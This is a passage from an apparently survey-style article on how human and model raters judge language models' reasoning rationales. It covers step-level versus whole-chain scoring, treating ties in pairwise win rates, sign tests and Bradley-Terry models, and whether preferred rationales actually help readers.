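| The question and answer as one statement | 0.043 | 0.505 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 |

Without the correction, the bare answer scores almost the maximum and far higher than the facts. After the correction, the facts score about three times as high as the bare answer, and adding the answer to the facts barely changes the score.

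RORA ranked the four models in the same order as the human raters. But its correlation with human scores for individual rationales was only 0.36, so it is better suited to comparing systems over many items than to judging a single rationale. It also does not check facts.

### Scoring the whole chain or each step

A rater can give one score to a whole chain of reasoning or judge its steps one at a time. *QEDBENCH* (2026) used whole-proof scores for university mathematics. Its 48 expert evaluators chose from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, where 0.25 meant a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 an oversight in the exposition. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A complete proof received full credit even if it used a different method from the reference solution.

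A single score shows how serious the flaws are but not where they occur, so the *QEDBENCH* evaluators also had to mark the errors in the text. *Beyond Correctness* instructs the judge to divide the solution into steps and find the earliest flawed one. If any step is flawed, the reasoning fails, even when the final answer is correct.

Yeadon and colleagues also look for the first error, which they define as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the model's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and abandoning it doesn't count as an error, but a false claim made along the way does. They chose the first error because raters would find it harder to identify the most damaging one.

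In a pilot study, six annotators read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step where the first error occurred. A verdict on a whole solution can be fairly dependable even when raters cannot agree on where the reasoning goes wrong.

The two kinds of score can also give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose that each step is sound with probability *p*, independently of the others. A chain of *n* steps is then fully sound with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 8,

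0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

so a model whose steps are 95% sound still makes at least one mistake in about a third of its chains. For 90% of eight-step chains to be fully sound, each step would have to be sound 98.7% of the time.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. In 100 chains of eight steps, a 5% error rate means 40 flawed steps out of 800. The average step score alone doesn't determine how many chains are sound, which could range from 60, if each flawed step is in a different chain, to 95, if the flawed steps fill five chains. An early mistake often spoils the steps that rely on it, so the true number is probably above the 66 expected if mistakes were independent.

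Raters' mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a rater wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and these errors are again independent, the rater will find fault with about a third of flawless eight-step chains.

### Right answers with bad reasons

Kawabata and Sugawara measured how often a model reaches the correct answer with an invalid rationale. They tested Llama-2 7B, a small model that is now several generations old, on StrategyQA, and it answered 59% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 then judged the rationales using the reference facts that come with each question. It accepted only 19% of those that had led to a correct answer, so about 11% of all solutions had both a correct answer and an accepted rationale.

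Guessing could account for much of this, since each question has only two possible answers. Suppose the model could work out a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest, with a 50% chance of being right each time. Then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.59, so *k* = 0.18. On this simple assumption, 41 of every 59 correct answers were lucky guesses, and we would not expect good rationales for those.

GPT-4 was also a strict judge, instructed to prefer "False" when in doubt and to reject claims that the reference facts did not mention. But this strictness probably explains little of the low figure. When Kawabata and Sugawara read 100 of the rejected StrategyQA rationales, they found errors in all but three, although they knew that GPT-4 had rejected them all. They did the same for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic.

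| Error type (% of rejected rationales) | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual only | 16 | 15 | 35 |
| Logical only | 43 | 46 | 22 |
| Factual and logical | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| Other | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| No errors | 7 | 3 | 10 |

A factual error contradicts the reference facts or the passage. A logical error is irrelevant material or a conclusion that does not follow from the earlier steps. "Other" includes explanations that are incomplete or only repeat the question. A rater who checked only the facts would have missed the flaw in nearly half of the rejected StrategyQA rationales.

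These flaws matter for training because developers often train a verifier, a model that picks the best of several solutions, by labelling a solution as good whenever its answer is correct. Kawabata and Sugawara gave such a verifier five StrategyQA solutions at a time, only one of which had a valid rationale. It picked that one 30% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

### Newer measurements

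Later evidence is mixed. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found that models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 relied on shortcuts in Olympiad problems instead of rigorous proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which answers were correct about 16 percentage points more often than the reasoning behind them. It also cites a 2024 finding that the gap grew with model size, but in its own tests the gap shrank for the largest and best models.

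In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade over 5,000 proofs written by models. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. For 112 problems with a definite final answer, the researchers kept only solutions that got the answer right, and the judges decided whether the proofs were valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

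Dekoninck and colleagues also write that 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof, but it is unclear whether they mean all its answers or only the correct ones. Roughly 30% to 40% of its correct answers lacked a valid proof, depending on which they mean. Gemini's loss may be partly grading error. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time if their mistakes were independent. If judges rejected 5% of valid proofs, even a model with perfect proofs would seem to lose 5%, but that is too little to explain o3's result.

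Yeadon and colleagues tested three newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Each question required an exact answer, so guessing would rarely have worked. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of those (15.6%) contained a false step.

Most of the errors did not harm the argument, though. Eight were in approaches the model abandoned or steps it later repaired, and seven were in side remarks. Another seven were calculation errors that did not affect the requested result. The argument failed to support the answer in only two solutions, or 1.3% of the correct ones.

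In one of these two solutions, the model had to say whether a violin's resonance frequency would rise or fall with a mute on the bridge. It answered "down" because it argued that the amplitude would fall, but the frequency also falls, so the answer was correct. In the other, the model had to count the values below 14 in a physical system. It wrongly claimed that two of them were identical, when they were about 11.79 and 11.85. Both were below 14, so the count was still right.

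A rater who fails a chain for any false step would therefore report 12 times the rate of invalid reasoning reported by one who asks whether the argument supports the answer. Both figures are uncertain because the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that access to the correct answers could have made subtle errors easier to miss.

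The drop from 81% invalid in 2024 to 15.6% or 1.3% is large enough to matter, but it reflects differences between the studies as well as progress. Guessing can produce correct answers on StrategyQA, and GPT-4 rejected unsupported claims that would have passed under the physics study's criteria.

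## Comparing two rationales: wins, ties and losses

Raters can also compare two rationales instead of marking each one separately. Suppose researchers want to know whether system A writes better rationales than system B. They collect one rationale from each system for each of 100 questions, and one rater judges each pair. System A wins 40 pairs, ties 35 and loses 25.

The researchers could report a win rate of 40%, 57.5% or 61.5%, depending on how they treat the ties. A different study design could also have produced different counts for the same rationales.

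### Setting up the comparison

Researchers first have to choose the items. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a fixed set of about 800 prompts: 350 general, 150 on reasoning and 300 on code. Annotators wrote most of them from scratch so that rival models were unlikely to have trained on them, and a filter kept the more complex ones. Cohere contrasts this set with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies to their own, often simpler, prompts. On easy items, both systems may write good rationales, and most verdicts will be ties. Hard items should produce fewer ties, but a win on them does not show that users would notice a difference on everyday questions.

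Lee (2026) argues in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that a curated set of prompts also makes differences easier to detect, because preferences vary less from prompt to prompt. The evidence is mixed, since in Lee's table the typical margin between two models is smaller on the curated set MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena.

Hiding the systems' names keeps their reputations out of the verdict. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested VIVALDI, a system that rewrites a model's advice to fit the model's stated values. They compared advice instead of rationales, but the same design would work for either. For each of 60 scenarios, they compared six versions of the system with a baseline, making 360 pairs. Annotators saw the responses labelled only "Response A" and "Response B", and the researchers kept the key in a separate file. A rater who knows a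 model's style may still recognise it, though.

The order of the two texts matters if raters tend to pick the one they read first. If a rater does this whenever two rationales seem equal, and the researchers always show system A's first, all 35 ties would become wins for A, for a score of 75 to 25. If the order is random, the 35 pairs should split about evenly. Each of those verdicts is still arbitrary, but the errors no longer favour one system. *LRHP* (2024) had GPT-4 judge every pair in both orders. Human raters might remember their first verdict, so researchers can show the two orders to different people.

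The instructions should also state a criterion. Rakshit and colleagues asked "Which demonstrates the stated values better?" and listed the values beside each pair. The criterion can decide the verdict. For example, one rationale might say "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime", and a longer one might add a definition of a prime number. A rater judging validity should record a tie, while one judging usefulness to a beginner will probably prefer the longer rationale. If the instructions ask only for "the better rationale", each rater has to choose a criterion, and the win rate will mix answers to different questions.

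Researchers also decide whether raters see the correct answer. A rater who sees it can reject a rationale for a wrong answer without following the argument, and may fill in gaps in a rationale for the right one. If raters don't see it, a persuasive argument for a wrong answer can win. Withholding the answer makes sense in a study of how convincing rationales are to ordinary users, who don't have an answer key either. For a study of validity, showing the answer is usually better, as long as raters know they must still check the steps.

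Researchers can let raters declare a tie or require them to pick a winner. Requiring a winner reveals faint preferences, but it also forces raters with no preference to guess. Rakshit and colleagues allowed ties but told annotators to use them sparingly. This instruction probably lowered their tie rate, so it would not be comparable with the rate from a study that offered ties freely.

Cohere gave annotators five options: either text could be much better or slightly better, or the two could tie. Its win rate counted "much better" and "slightly better" equally, which can hide a large difference in how strongly annotators preferred each system. For example, if all 40 of system A's wins over system B were slight and all 25 of its losses were "much better" verdicts for B, counting those verdicts double would put B ahead by 50 to 40. Cohere found that using the full scale did not change how its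 models ranked, but that the extra options made annotators more confident in their choices.

### What a tie can mean

A rater may record a tie for several reasons, each with different implications for the systems. The table gives pairs of rationales that might tie when both systems correctly answer that 91 is not prime.

| Reason for the tie | One rationale | The other rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | "7 × 13 = 91." | "91 divided by 7 is exactly 13." |
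| Equally bad | "No number ending in 1 is prime." | "91 is odd, so it is not prime." |
| Identical text | "7 × 13 = 91." | "7 × 13 = 91." |
| No difference the rater can detect | "If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave 1. It leaves 64." | "If 91 were prime, dividing 3⁹⁰ by 91 would leave 1. It leaves 27." |

In the last row, the argument about 2⁹⁰ is valid because the remainder really is 64, but the one about 3⁹⁰ is false because the remainder is 1. A rater who cannot check either calculation may reasonably record a tie, while a mathematician would record a win. Such a tie depends on the rater's knowledge and available time as well as on the rationales.

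*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), a study of how to choose prompts for human comparisons, let annotators answer "both good" or "both bad" but counted both as ties. The combined count is enough to decide which system is better, but not whether either is good enough to use. If 20 of the 35 ties in the worked example were "both bad", system A would have written a bad rationale for at least 20% of the questions, whatever its win rate. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), in which annotators judged the realism of simulated questions from Supreme Court justices, reports a separate "bad rate" as well as a win rate. Cohere's annotators scored each text from 1 to 5 before comparing the two, and these scores can also be used to separate good ties from bad ones.

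A program can find pairs of identical rationales, so researchers don't need to pay raters to read them. Researchers should still count these pairs as ties if they want to know how often users would notice a difference. Leaving them out would make the systems seem less alike than they are.

Two very different rationales can also tie because their strengths balance out. In *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement*, Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues (2024) had a model score explanations on coherence, clarity, relevance, depth and factual accuracy, then added the five scores. Equal totals counted as a tie, so a clear explanation with a factual error could tie with an accurate but muddled one. A human rater who weighs the same qualities could also call them a tie, but someone who cares mostly about accuracy, such as a doctor, or about clarity, such as a copy editor, would probably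 prefer one of them.

### Turning verdicts into a win rate

*W*, *T* and *L* are system A's wins, ties and losses, and *n* is their total. The last column below shows each measure's value if the systems were evenly matched and 35% of pairs still tied.

| Treatment of ties | Formula | System A | Evenly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win | (W + T/2) / n | 57.5% | 50% |
| Dropped | W / (W + L) | 61.5% | 50% |
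| Not a win | W / n | 40% | 32.5% |
| A full win | (W + T) / n | 75% | 67.5% |
| Net advantage | (W − L) / n | 15 points | 0 points |

System A is ahead, although its 40% win rate could be misread as a loss. With this many ties, a system needs only 32.5% to break even. Villa-Arenas and colleagues count only wins in their win rate, but they prevent this misreading by also calculating separate rates for ties and losses.

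Cohere counts a tie as half a win, as does *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark that uses a model as the judge. This win rate is always 50% plus half the net advantage, here 50 + 15/2 = 57.5, so it doesn't show how many pairs tied. Cohere reports a win rate of 50.4% for Command A against OpenAI's GPT-4o on the 350 general prompts. If each prompt received one verdict, this could come from 176 wins, 1 tie and 173 losses, or from 3 wins, 347 ties and no losses. In the first case, users would often prefer one model's reply, while in the second they would rarely notice a difference.

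Rakshit and colleagues exclude ties from the win rate and say they report a separate tie rate. *LRHP* also excludes ties from its win rate. Readers need the tie rate because the same win rate can come from very different numbers of decisive pairs. For example, one version of VIVALDI won 68.0% against its baseline on the 60 scenarios. If each pair received one verdict, a win rate of exactly 68% means either 34 wins in 50 decisive pairs or 17 wins in 25. Counting each tie as half a win would make the win rate 65% in the first case and 57.5% in the second.

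Ispas and colleagues checked how often their automatic scores picked the more faithful of two answers, and reported three figures, counting a tie as 0, 0.5 or 1 point. For system A, these would be 40%, 57.5% and 75%. If raters had been forced to choose a winner in the tied cases and had kept their other verdicts, system A's win rate would have been between 40% and 75%.

The choice of rule can change which system ranks first. Suppose A and two other systems, P and Q, have each been compared with system B 100 times.

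| System | Wins, ties, losses | Ties as half | Ties dropped | Wins over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 35, 25 | **57.5%** | 61.5% | 40% |
| P | 45, 10, 45 | 50% | 50% | **45%** |
| Q | 14, 80, 6 | 54% | **70%** | 14% |

Each rule puts a different system first. Counting wins over all pairs favours P, which wins only as often as it loses but rarely ties. Dropping ties favours Q, which is usually indistinguishable from B. Counting each tie as half a win seems the best single summary, because it gives credit only for a net advantage over all the items, but it should be reported with the numbers of wins, ties and losses. In practice, systems often have similar tie rates and the rules agree. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* found that giving partial credit for ties barely changed the order of its models.

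### Combining the verdicts of two raters

If two raters judge each pair, researchers need a rule for combining their verdicts. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023), a survey that also ran its own human study, compared 16 models' answers to 50 questions, for a total of 6,000 pairs. Two annotators judged each of 2,400 pairs, and one judged each of the other 3,600.

When both annotators gave the same verdict, that was the result. When one recorded a tie and the other a preference, the preference became the result. When they preferred different models, the result was a tie.

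Suppose another rater judges the 100 pairs from the worked example and also records 40 wins, 35 ties and 25 losses for system A, but disagrees with the first rater on some pairs.

| | Other rater: win | Other rater: tie | Other rater: loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rater: win | 25 | 11 | 4 |
| Original rater: tie | 11 | 17 | 7 |
| Original rater: loss | 4 | 7 | 14 |

Under the survey's rule, A has 25 + 11 + 11 = 47 wins and 14 + 7 + 7 = 28 losses, which leaves 25 ties. A stricter rule that counted a win or loss only if both raters recorded it would give 25 wins, 61 ties and 14 losses. A's net advantage is 19 points under the survey's rule and 11 under the stricter one, although each rater's own verdicts gave A an advantage of 15.

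The survey's rule treats a tie as if the rater had no opinion. That is reasonable when the rater could see no difference, but it discards the opinion of a rater who carefully judged two rationales equally good. The rule also removes many ties from the pairs with two annotators but none from the pairs with one. The survey combined both groups in its final ranking, so a tie did not mean quite the same thing in each.

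Counting opposite preferences as a tie can also hide disagreement about what makes a rationale good. One annotator may firmly prefer a short rationale, and another may just as firmly prefer a detailed one. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* counts such pairs as ties too, but lists them in a separate column so that readers can distinguish them from the ties that annotators recorded.

Researchers can avoid these rules by averaging the verdicts. If a win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, a pair with one win and one tie scores 0.75. The average over all 100 pairs is then 57.5%, the same as for each rater alone.

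### Testing whether the difference could be chance

The sign test checks whether a lead such as 40 to 25 could easily arise by chance. It drops the ties and assumes that A is equally likely to win or lose each of the 65 decisive pairs, as if each verdict were the toss of a fair coin. It then adds up the probabilities of all results at least as lopsided as the one observed, and doubles the sum because B could have been the one ahead:

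p = 2 × [C(65, 40) + C(65, 41) + … + C(65, 65)] / 2⁶⁵ ≈ 0.08

Here C(65, 40) is the number of ways to choose which 40 of the 65 pairs A wins. If the systems were evenly matched, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result is suggestive but not statistically significant.

A confidence interval shows how large or small the advantage could plausibly be. For a share *s* of *m* decisive pairs, Wilson's formula gives the 95% interval

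[s + z²/2m ± z√(s(1 − s)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m), with z = 1.96

For 40 wins in 65 decisive pairs, the interval runs from about 49% to 72%, so System A may be no better than B, or it may win nearly three-quarters of the decisive pairs. As Lee stresses, an inconclusive comparison does not show that two models are equivalent. The study may have collected too few verdicts.

Ties require some care if they count as half. Researchers might treat 57.5% as if it were 57.5 wins in 100 pairs, which gives an interval of about 48% to 67%. But a score of 0.5 lies closer to the average than a win or a loss does, so scores with many ties vary less. The correct standard error is

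√{[(W + T/4)/n − 0.575²] / n} = √{[0.4875 − 0.3306] / 100} ≈ 0.040

and the interval is 57.5% ± 7.8 points, or about 50% to 65%.

Lee also drops ties and calls this a best case, because it leaves only the verdicts that favour one side. Lee reports that other ways of counting ties reduced the estimated margin and increased the number of judgements needed. In the worked example, counting each tie as half a win reduces A's lead over 50% from 11.5 points to 7.5. The standard error also falls, from 6.2 points to 4.0, so the lead is about 1.9 standard errors in both cases and the evidence that A is better hardly changes.

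The sign test can ignore ties because they favour neither system, but 61.5% describes only the decisive pairs. If researchers apply it to all 100 pairs, they assume that the ties would have split in the same proportion had raters been forced to choose. A result of 8 wins, 87 ties and 5 losses also gives 61.5%, although the systems are almost indistinguishable.

The effect of removing the tie option depends on why raters recorded ties. If they had no preference in the 35 tied pairs and had to guess, those pairs might have split 18 to 17. System A would then lead by 58 to 42, and the p-value would rise to 0.13 because guesses add noise. If they had faint preferences in line with their other verdicts, the pairs might have split 22 to 13. The lead would then be 62 to 38 and the p-value 0.02. Forbidding ties therefore helps only if raters can detect differences that they would otherwise record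 as ties.

The tie rate also affects significance. For the version of VIVALDI that won 68.0%, the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.015 if it won 34 of 50 decisive pairs, but 0.11 if it won 17 of 25. The percentage alone doesn't show which applies.

All these calculations assume that verdicts are independent, which is plausible if each comes from a different item and a different rater. But if five people judge each of 20 items, all five may react to the same unusual rationale, and the 100 verdicts will contain less information than 100 independent ones.

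### Comparing more than two systems

Sixteen systems make 120 possible pairings, and a table of 120 win rates doesn't provide an obvious ranking. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each system *i* a positive number πᵢ for its strength. The probability that it beats system *j* is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so researchers can set one strength to 1. They then choose values for the others that make the observed verdicts most probable.

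The model has no place for ties. In 1970, Roger Davidson added a number ν (the Greek letter nu) that controls how common they are:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

If ν = 0, ties are impossible and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. For a given ν, ties are most likely when the systems are equally strong.

With only systems A and B, the values can be calculated directly from the counts. If B's strength is set to 1, A's strength is 40/25 = 1.6 and ν is 35/√(40 × 25) ≈ 1.107. The denominator is then 1.6 + 1 + 1.4 = 4, which reproduces the original shares of 40% wins, 35% ties and 25% losses.

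The model is more useful for pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose that B wins 60% of its decisive pairs against system C, so B is 1.5 times as strong as C. System A is then 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 times as strong as C. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that A would win 2.4/3.4 = 70.6% of decisive pairs against C. If ν stays the same, Davidson's model predicts

P(A beats C) = 2.4 / (2.4 + 1 + 1.107 × √2.4) ≈ 0.469

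along with ties in 33.5% of pairs and losses in 19.6%.

These predictions depend on the assumption that one number can capture how good a system's rationales are. Suppose system A tends to beat B because its rationales are clearer, B tends to beat C because its rationales are more detailed, and C tends to beat A because its rationales are more accurate. If the favored system wins 60% of the decisive pairs in each matchup and all matchups are equally common, the model assigns all three systems the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate in every matchup. Davidson's model also uses a single ν, so it fits poorly if some raters avoid ties and others record them freely. Researchers can test both assumptions by comparing the predictions with the observed verdicts for each matchup.

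The 2023 survey of 16 models instead used Elo ratings, best known from chess. Each model started with 1,000 points, and its rating changed after every win or loss but not after a tie, with larger changes for unexpected results. Elo uses the same relation between strength and winning as the Bradley-Terry model, on a different scale. In the survey, a lead of 50 points implied a win rate of 57%, and the observed rate for one such pair was 55%. But Elo ratings depend on the order of the verdicts, unlike a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the verdicts at once. The survey shuffled the verdicts 1,000 times to reduce this effect and still described Elo as unstable.

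### An early study that ranked rationales

*STaR* (2022) is an early study in which people compared model-written rationales. In its training method, a model writes rationales for many questions and then trains on those that led to correct answers. For questions it gets wrong, it can also be given the correct answer and write a rationale for it. The method raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, from 36.6% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options.

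For the human study, the researchers randomly selected 50 questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, so raters could not prefer a rationale just because its answer was right. This also limited the study to questions the untrained model could solve, which were at most about 37% of the total and probably the easier ones.

Each question came with three rationales: one from the untrained model, one from the trained model and one written by a person. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked the rationales for 10 questions, in random order, by how well they justified the answer. This gave 200 rankings, an average of four per question.

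A ranking of three rationales implies three pairwise verdicts. If a rater ranks the trained model first, the untrained model second and the person third, the trained model beats both others and the untrained model beats the person. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) converts experts' rankings of three reports in the same way, with ties allowed. The three verdicts are not independent, because two of them can determine the third. A ranking also cannot record a circular preference, such as preferring the trained model to the untrained one, the untrained one to the person, and the person to the trained one.

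The crowdworkers were "30% more likely" to rank the trained model's rationales above the untrained model's (p = .039). A ratio of 1.3 wins to 1 loss fits this p-value much better than a 65% to 35% split, which would give a p-value far below .001 over 200 rankings. The 1.3 to 1 ratio corresponds to about 113 wins and 87 losses, or a win rate of 56.5%.

These counts are inferred from the published percentage and the number of rankings. They give a p-value of 0.038 in a one-sided sign test, which counts only results in favour of the trained model, and 0.077 in a two-sided test. The reported p-value therefore appears to be one-sided. The two-sided value is close to that of the worked example. Both tests also treat the 200 rankings as independent, although each worker supplied 10 of them. The study is therefore weaker evidence that training improved the rationales than its p-value suggests.

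The crowdworkers were also 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's rationales to those written by people (p < .001), or about 127 wins and 73 losses. This lead is much harder to attribute to chance, but the human rationales came from CoS-E, the collection in which most rationales added no background knowledge. *STaR* does not claim that the model had reached human level, and attributes the result to the difficulty of getting people to write good rationales. The workers also could not reject all three rationales when ranking them, whereas raters in the earlier test of CoS-E could answer "neither" and usually did.

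## What raters reward when they choose a rationale

In the *STaR* study, crowdworkers preferred the trained model's rationales to the human ones. It is tempting to conclude that the model wrote better rationales, but that conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Raters prefer system A's rationales to system B's.
2. They prefer them for certain qualities, such as correctness or a confident tone.
3. Those qualities make a rationale better for its purpose.

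A significant sign test supports only the first premise, and only for the raters, items and instructions in the study. It cannot show why raters chose A's rationales or whether a student would learn more from them.

### The attributes behind a preference

Li and colleagues studied which qualities raters had rewarded in two existing collections of human verdicts. They used GPT-4o to select 1,367 questions about mathematics and logic from Chatbot Arena, where many other questions do not call for a rationale. They also kept 80 questions from MT-Bench.

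Three language models scored the rationales on 12 attributes, and the paper's first three authors scored a random sample. Li and colleagues then trained a program to predict the raters' verdicts from these scores. They measured each attribute's contribution to a prediction with SHAP, a method that averages the attribute's effect over every order in which the scores can be added.

Suppose the program gives a rationale a 50% chance of winning without any scores, 70% with the correctness score alone, 65% with the plausibility score alone and 75% with both. Correctness adds 20 points if it is added first and 10 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 15. Plausibility adds 15 or 5, so its value is 10. Correct rationales tend to sound plausible, and SHAP splits the credit for this overlap between the two attributes, but it cannot show which one raters responded to.

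Li and colleagues list the five most influential attributes for each dataset and each source of scores (three models and the human annotators), which makes eight lists.

| Attribute | Lists that include it | Lists in which a higher score lowered the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 8 | 0 |
| Completeness | 7 | 0 |
| Informativeness | 7 | 2 |
| Plausibility | 5 | 0 |
| Conciseness | 5 | 2 |
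| Arithmetic accuracy | 3 | 0 |
| Consistency with the question | 2 | 2 |
| Faithfulness | 1 | 0 |
| Self-consistency | 1 | 0 |
| Lack of repetition | 1 | 0 |

Correctness appears in every list, but Li and colleagues define it to include the final answer, so raters may have rewarded a right answer without checking the steps. Plausibility, which they define as sounding right "regardless of truth", appears in all four lists for Chatbot Arena.

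Faithfulness appears only in the list that uses the OLMo model's scores for Chatbot Arena, and in neither list from the human annotators. Raters could not observe faithfulness, so its absence from the human lists does not mean that they are indifferent to it.

The finer details of the lists are less reliable. On Chatbot Arena, conciseness made a win less likely according to Gemini's scores but more likely according to OLMo's. On MT-Bench, two lists imply that raters preferred rationales that contradicted the question, which is more likely a quirk of a small dataset than a real preference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement among the three annotators and that the results may not extend beyond mathematics and logic.

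### Why people preferred GPT-3's explanations

Researchers can learn more about raters' reasons if they control what raters compare. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with explanations that crowdworkers had written for three existing datasets. CoS-E and ECQA contain explanations of answers to CommonsenseQA questions, and e-SNLI contains explanations of why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

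Wiegreffe and colleagues showed GPT-3 between 8 and 24 examples of good explanations, then gave it a new question with the correct answer and asked it to explain that answer. Three crowdworkers judged each pair of explanations, with 250 pairs per dataset. The researchers ran the comparison once with examples from the datasets and once with examples they wrote themselves.

| Dataset | Source of examples | Preferred the human explanation | Tie | Preferred GPT-3's |
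|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Dataset | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | Dataset | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | Researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | Dataset | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| e-SNLI | Researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

With the better examples, raters clearly preferred GPT-3's explanations to those in CoS-E and chose them about as often as those in ECQA. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that GPT-3's explanations were at least as good as the human ones more than half the time on all three datasets. For e-SNLI, the figure is 50.4% with every tie counted in GPT-3's favor, and raters preferred the human explanation more often than GPT-3's.

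Both explanations in a pair supported the same correct answer, so accuracy could not sway the verdicts, but the decision not to show raters the other answer options probably did. ECQA's explanations also give reasons why those options are wrong, so part of each explanation would have seemed irrelevant. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge a possible slight bias against ECQA. A student who had to choose among all five options might have preferred ECQA's longer explanation.

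Crowdworkers also rated explanations one at a time. ECQA's explanations scored higher than GPT-3's for new information (0.6 against 0.1) and for supporting the answer, but crowdworkers judged GPT-3's acceptable more often. Across all the explanations, acceptability correlated at 0.31 with grammar, 0.22 with support for the answer and 0.05 with new information. These correlations are too weak for any single quality to explain what the raters accepted.

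Wiegreffe and colleagues then trained filters to predict which explanations all three raters would accept. For CommonsenseQA, a filter that saw only the explanation scored 54.1 on a measure of how well it ranked acceptable explanations above the rest. The full filter, which also saw the question and answer, scored 64.0, and rating every explanation the same would have scored 31.8. The explanation alone therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the full filter's improvement over that baseline. Some of that is reasonable, since a reader can spot bad grammar or a false claim without seeing the question. But a rater who relied mostly on such cues would fail to notice when a true, fluent explanation was irrelevant.

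An explanation from GPT-3 could also beat a human one without being good. The three raters unanimously accepted only 46.3% of its explanations for CommonsenseQA and 31.5% of those for the sentence task.

The ratings are even weaker evidence of faithfulness. When GPT-3 answered the CommonsenseQA questions itself, it got 50.8% right. Raters scored its explanations about equally well whether or not it could answer the question, so it could write acceptable explanations for answers it would not have given.

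### Liking a rationale and benefiting from it

Testing the third premise requires measuring how well a rationale serves its purpose, as well as how much people like it. Kunz and colleagues compared their ratings of explanations with how much the same kinds of explanation helped BERT, a small language model used as a classifier, to answer questions. One version of GPT-2 had been trained only to write explanations, and another to answer and explain together. The results for ECQA were as follows.

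| Source of explanations | Rated valid | Rated factually correct | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.8% |
| Model that only explains | 28.5% | 44.3% | 46.0% |
| Model that answers and explains | 10.7% | 33.3% | 46.8% |
| People | 49.0% | 59.3% | 94.5% |

Raters found valid reasoning almost three times as often in the explanations from the model that only explains, but the classifier did no better with them. Kunz and colleagues suggest that even nonsense can give a classifier useful context, though they did not test this. When a question asked how an archaeologist felt on seeing fake artefacts, an explanation about someone "in fear of being embarrassed" made no sense, but its words may have hinted at better answers than the one under consideration.

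Ratings may still be useful despite these results, since the human explanations had the highest ratings and also helped the classifier most. Some of that help came from leakage, because a number of the explanations state that an option is incorrect. A classifier can also benefit from text that would only confuse a person.

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, directly measured how much rationales help people. They used StrategyQA and OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Five crowdworkers answered each question, read a model's rationale and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer each time and sorted the rationales into three groups.

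| Majority answer | Label | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | Useful | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Wrong after | Not useful | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Right both times | Unsure | 47.2% | 29.9% |

Joshi and colleagues describe the "not useful" rationales as misleading, but this group also includes questions that people got wrong both before and after reading the rationale. On StrategyQA, the majority was right 65.0% of the time after reading the rationales. Before reading them, it could have been right anywhere from 47.2% to 82.2% of the time, with the highest figure applying if every "not useful" rationale changed a right answer to a wrong one. These shares alone therefore cannot show whether the rationales helped overall.

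A rationale can also be useful without being valid. One question asked whether the gangster Al Capone, born in 1899, could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a cultural movement of the 1920s. The "useful" rationale dated the start of the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. Both dates are wrong, but the rationale led readers to change their answer to "yes", which is correct.

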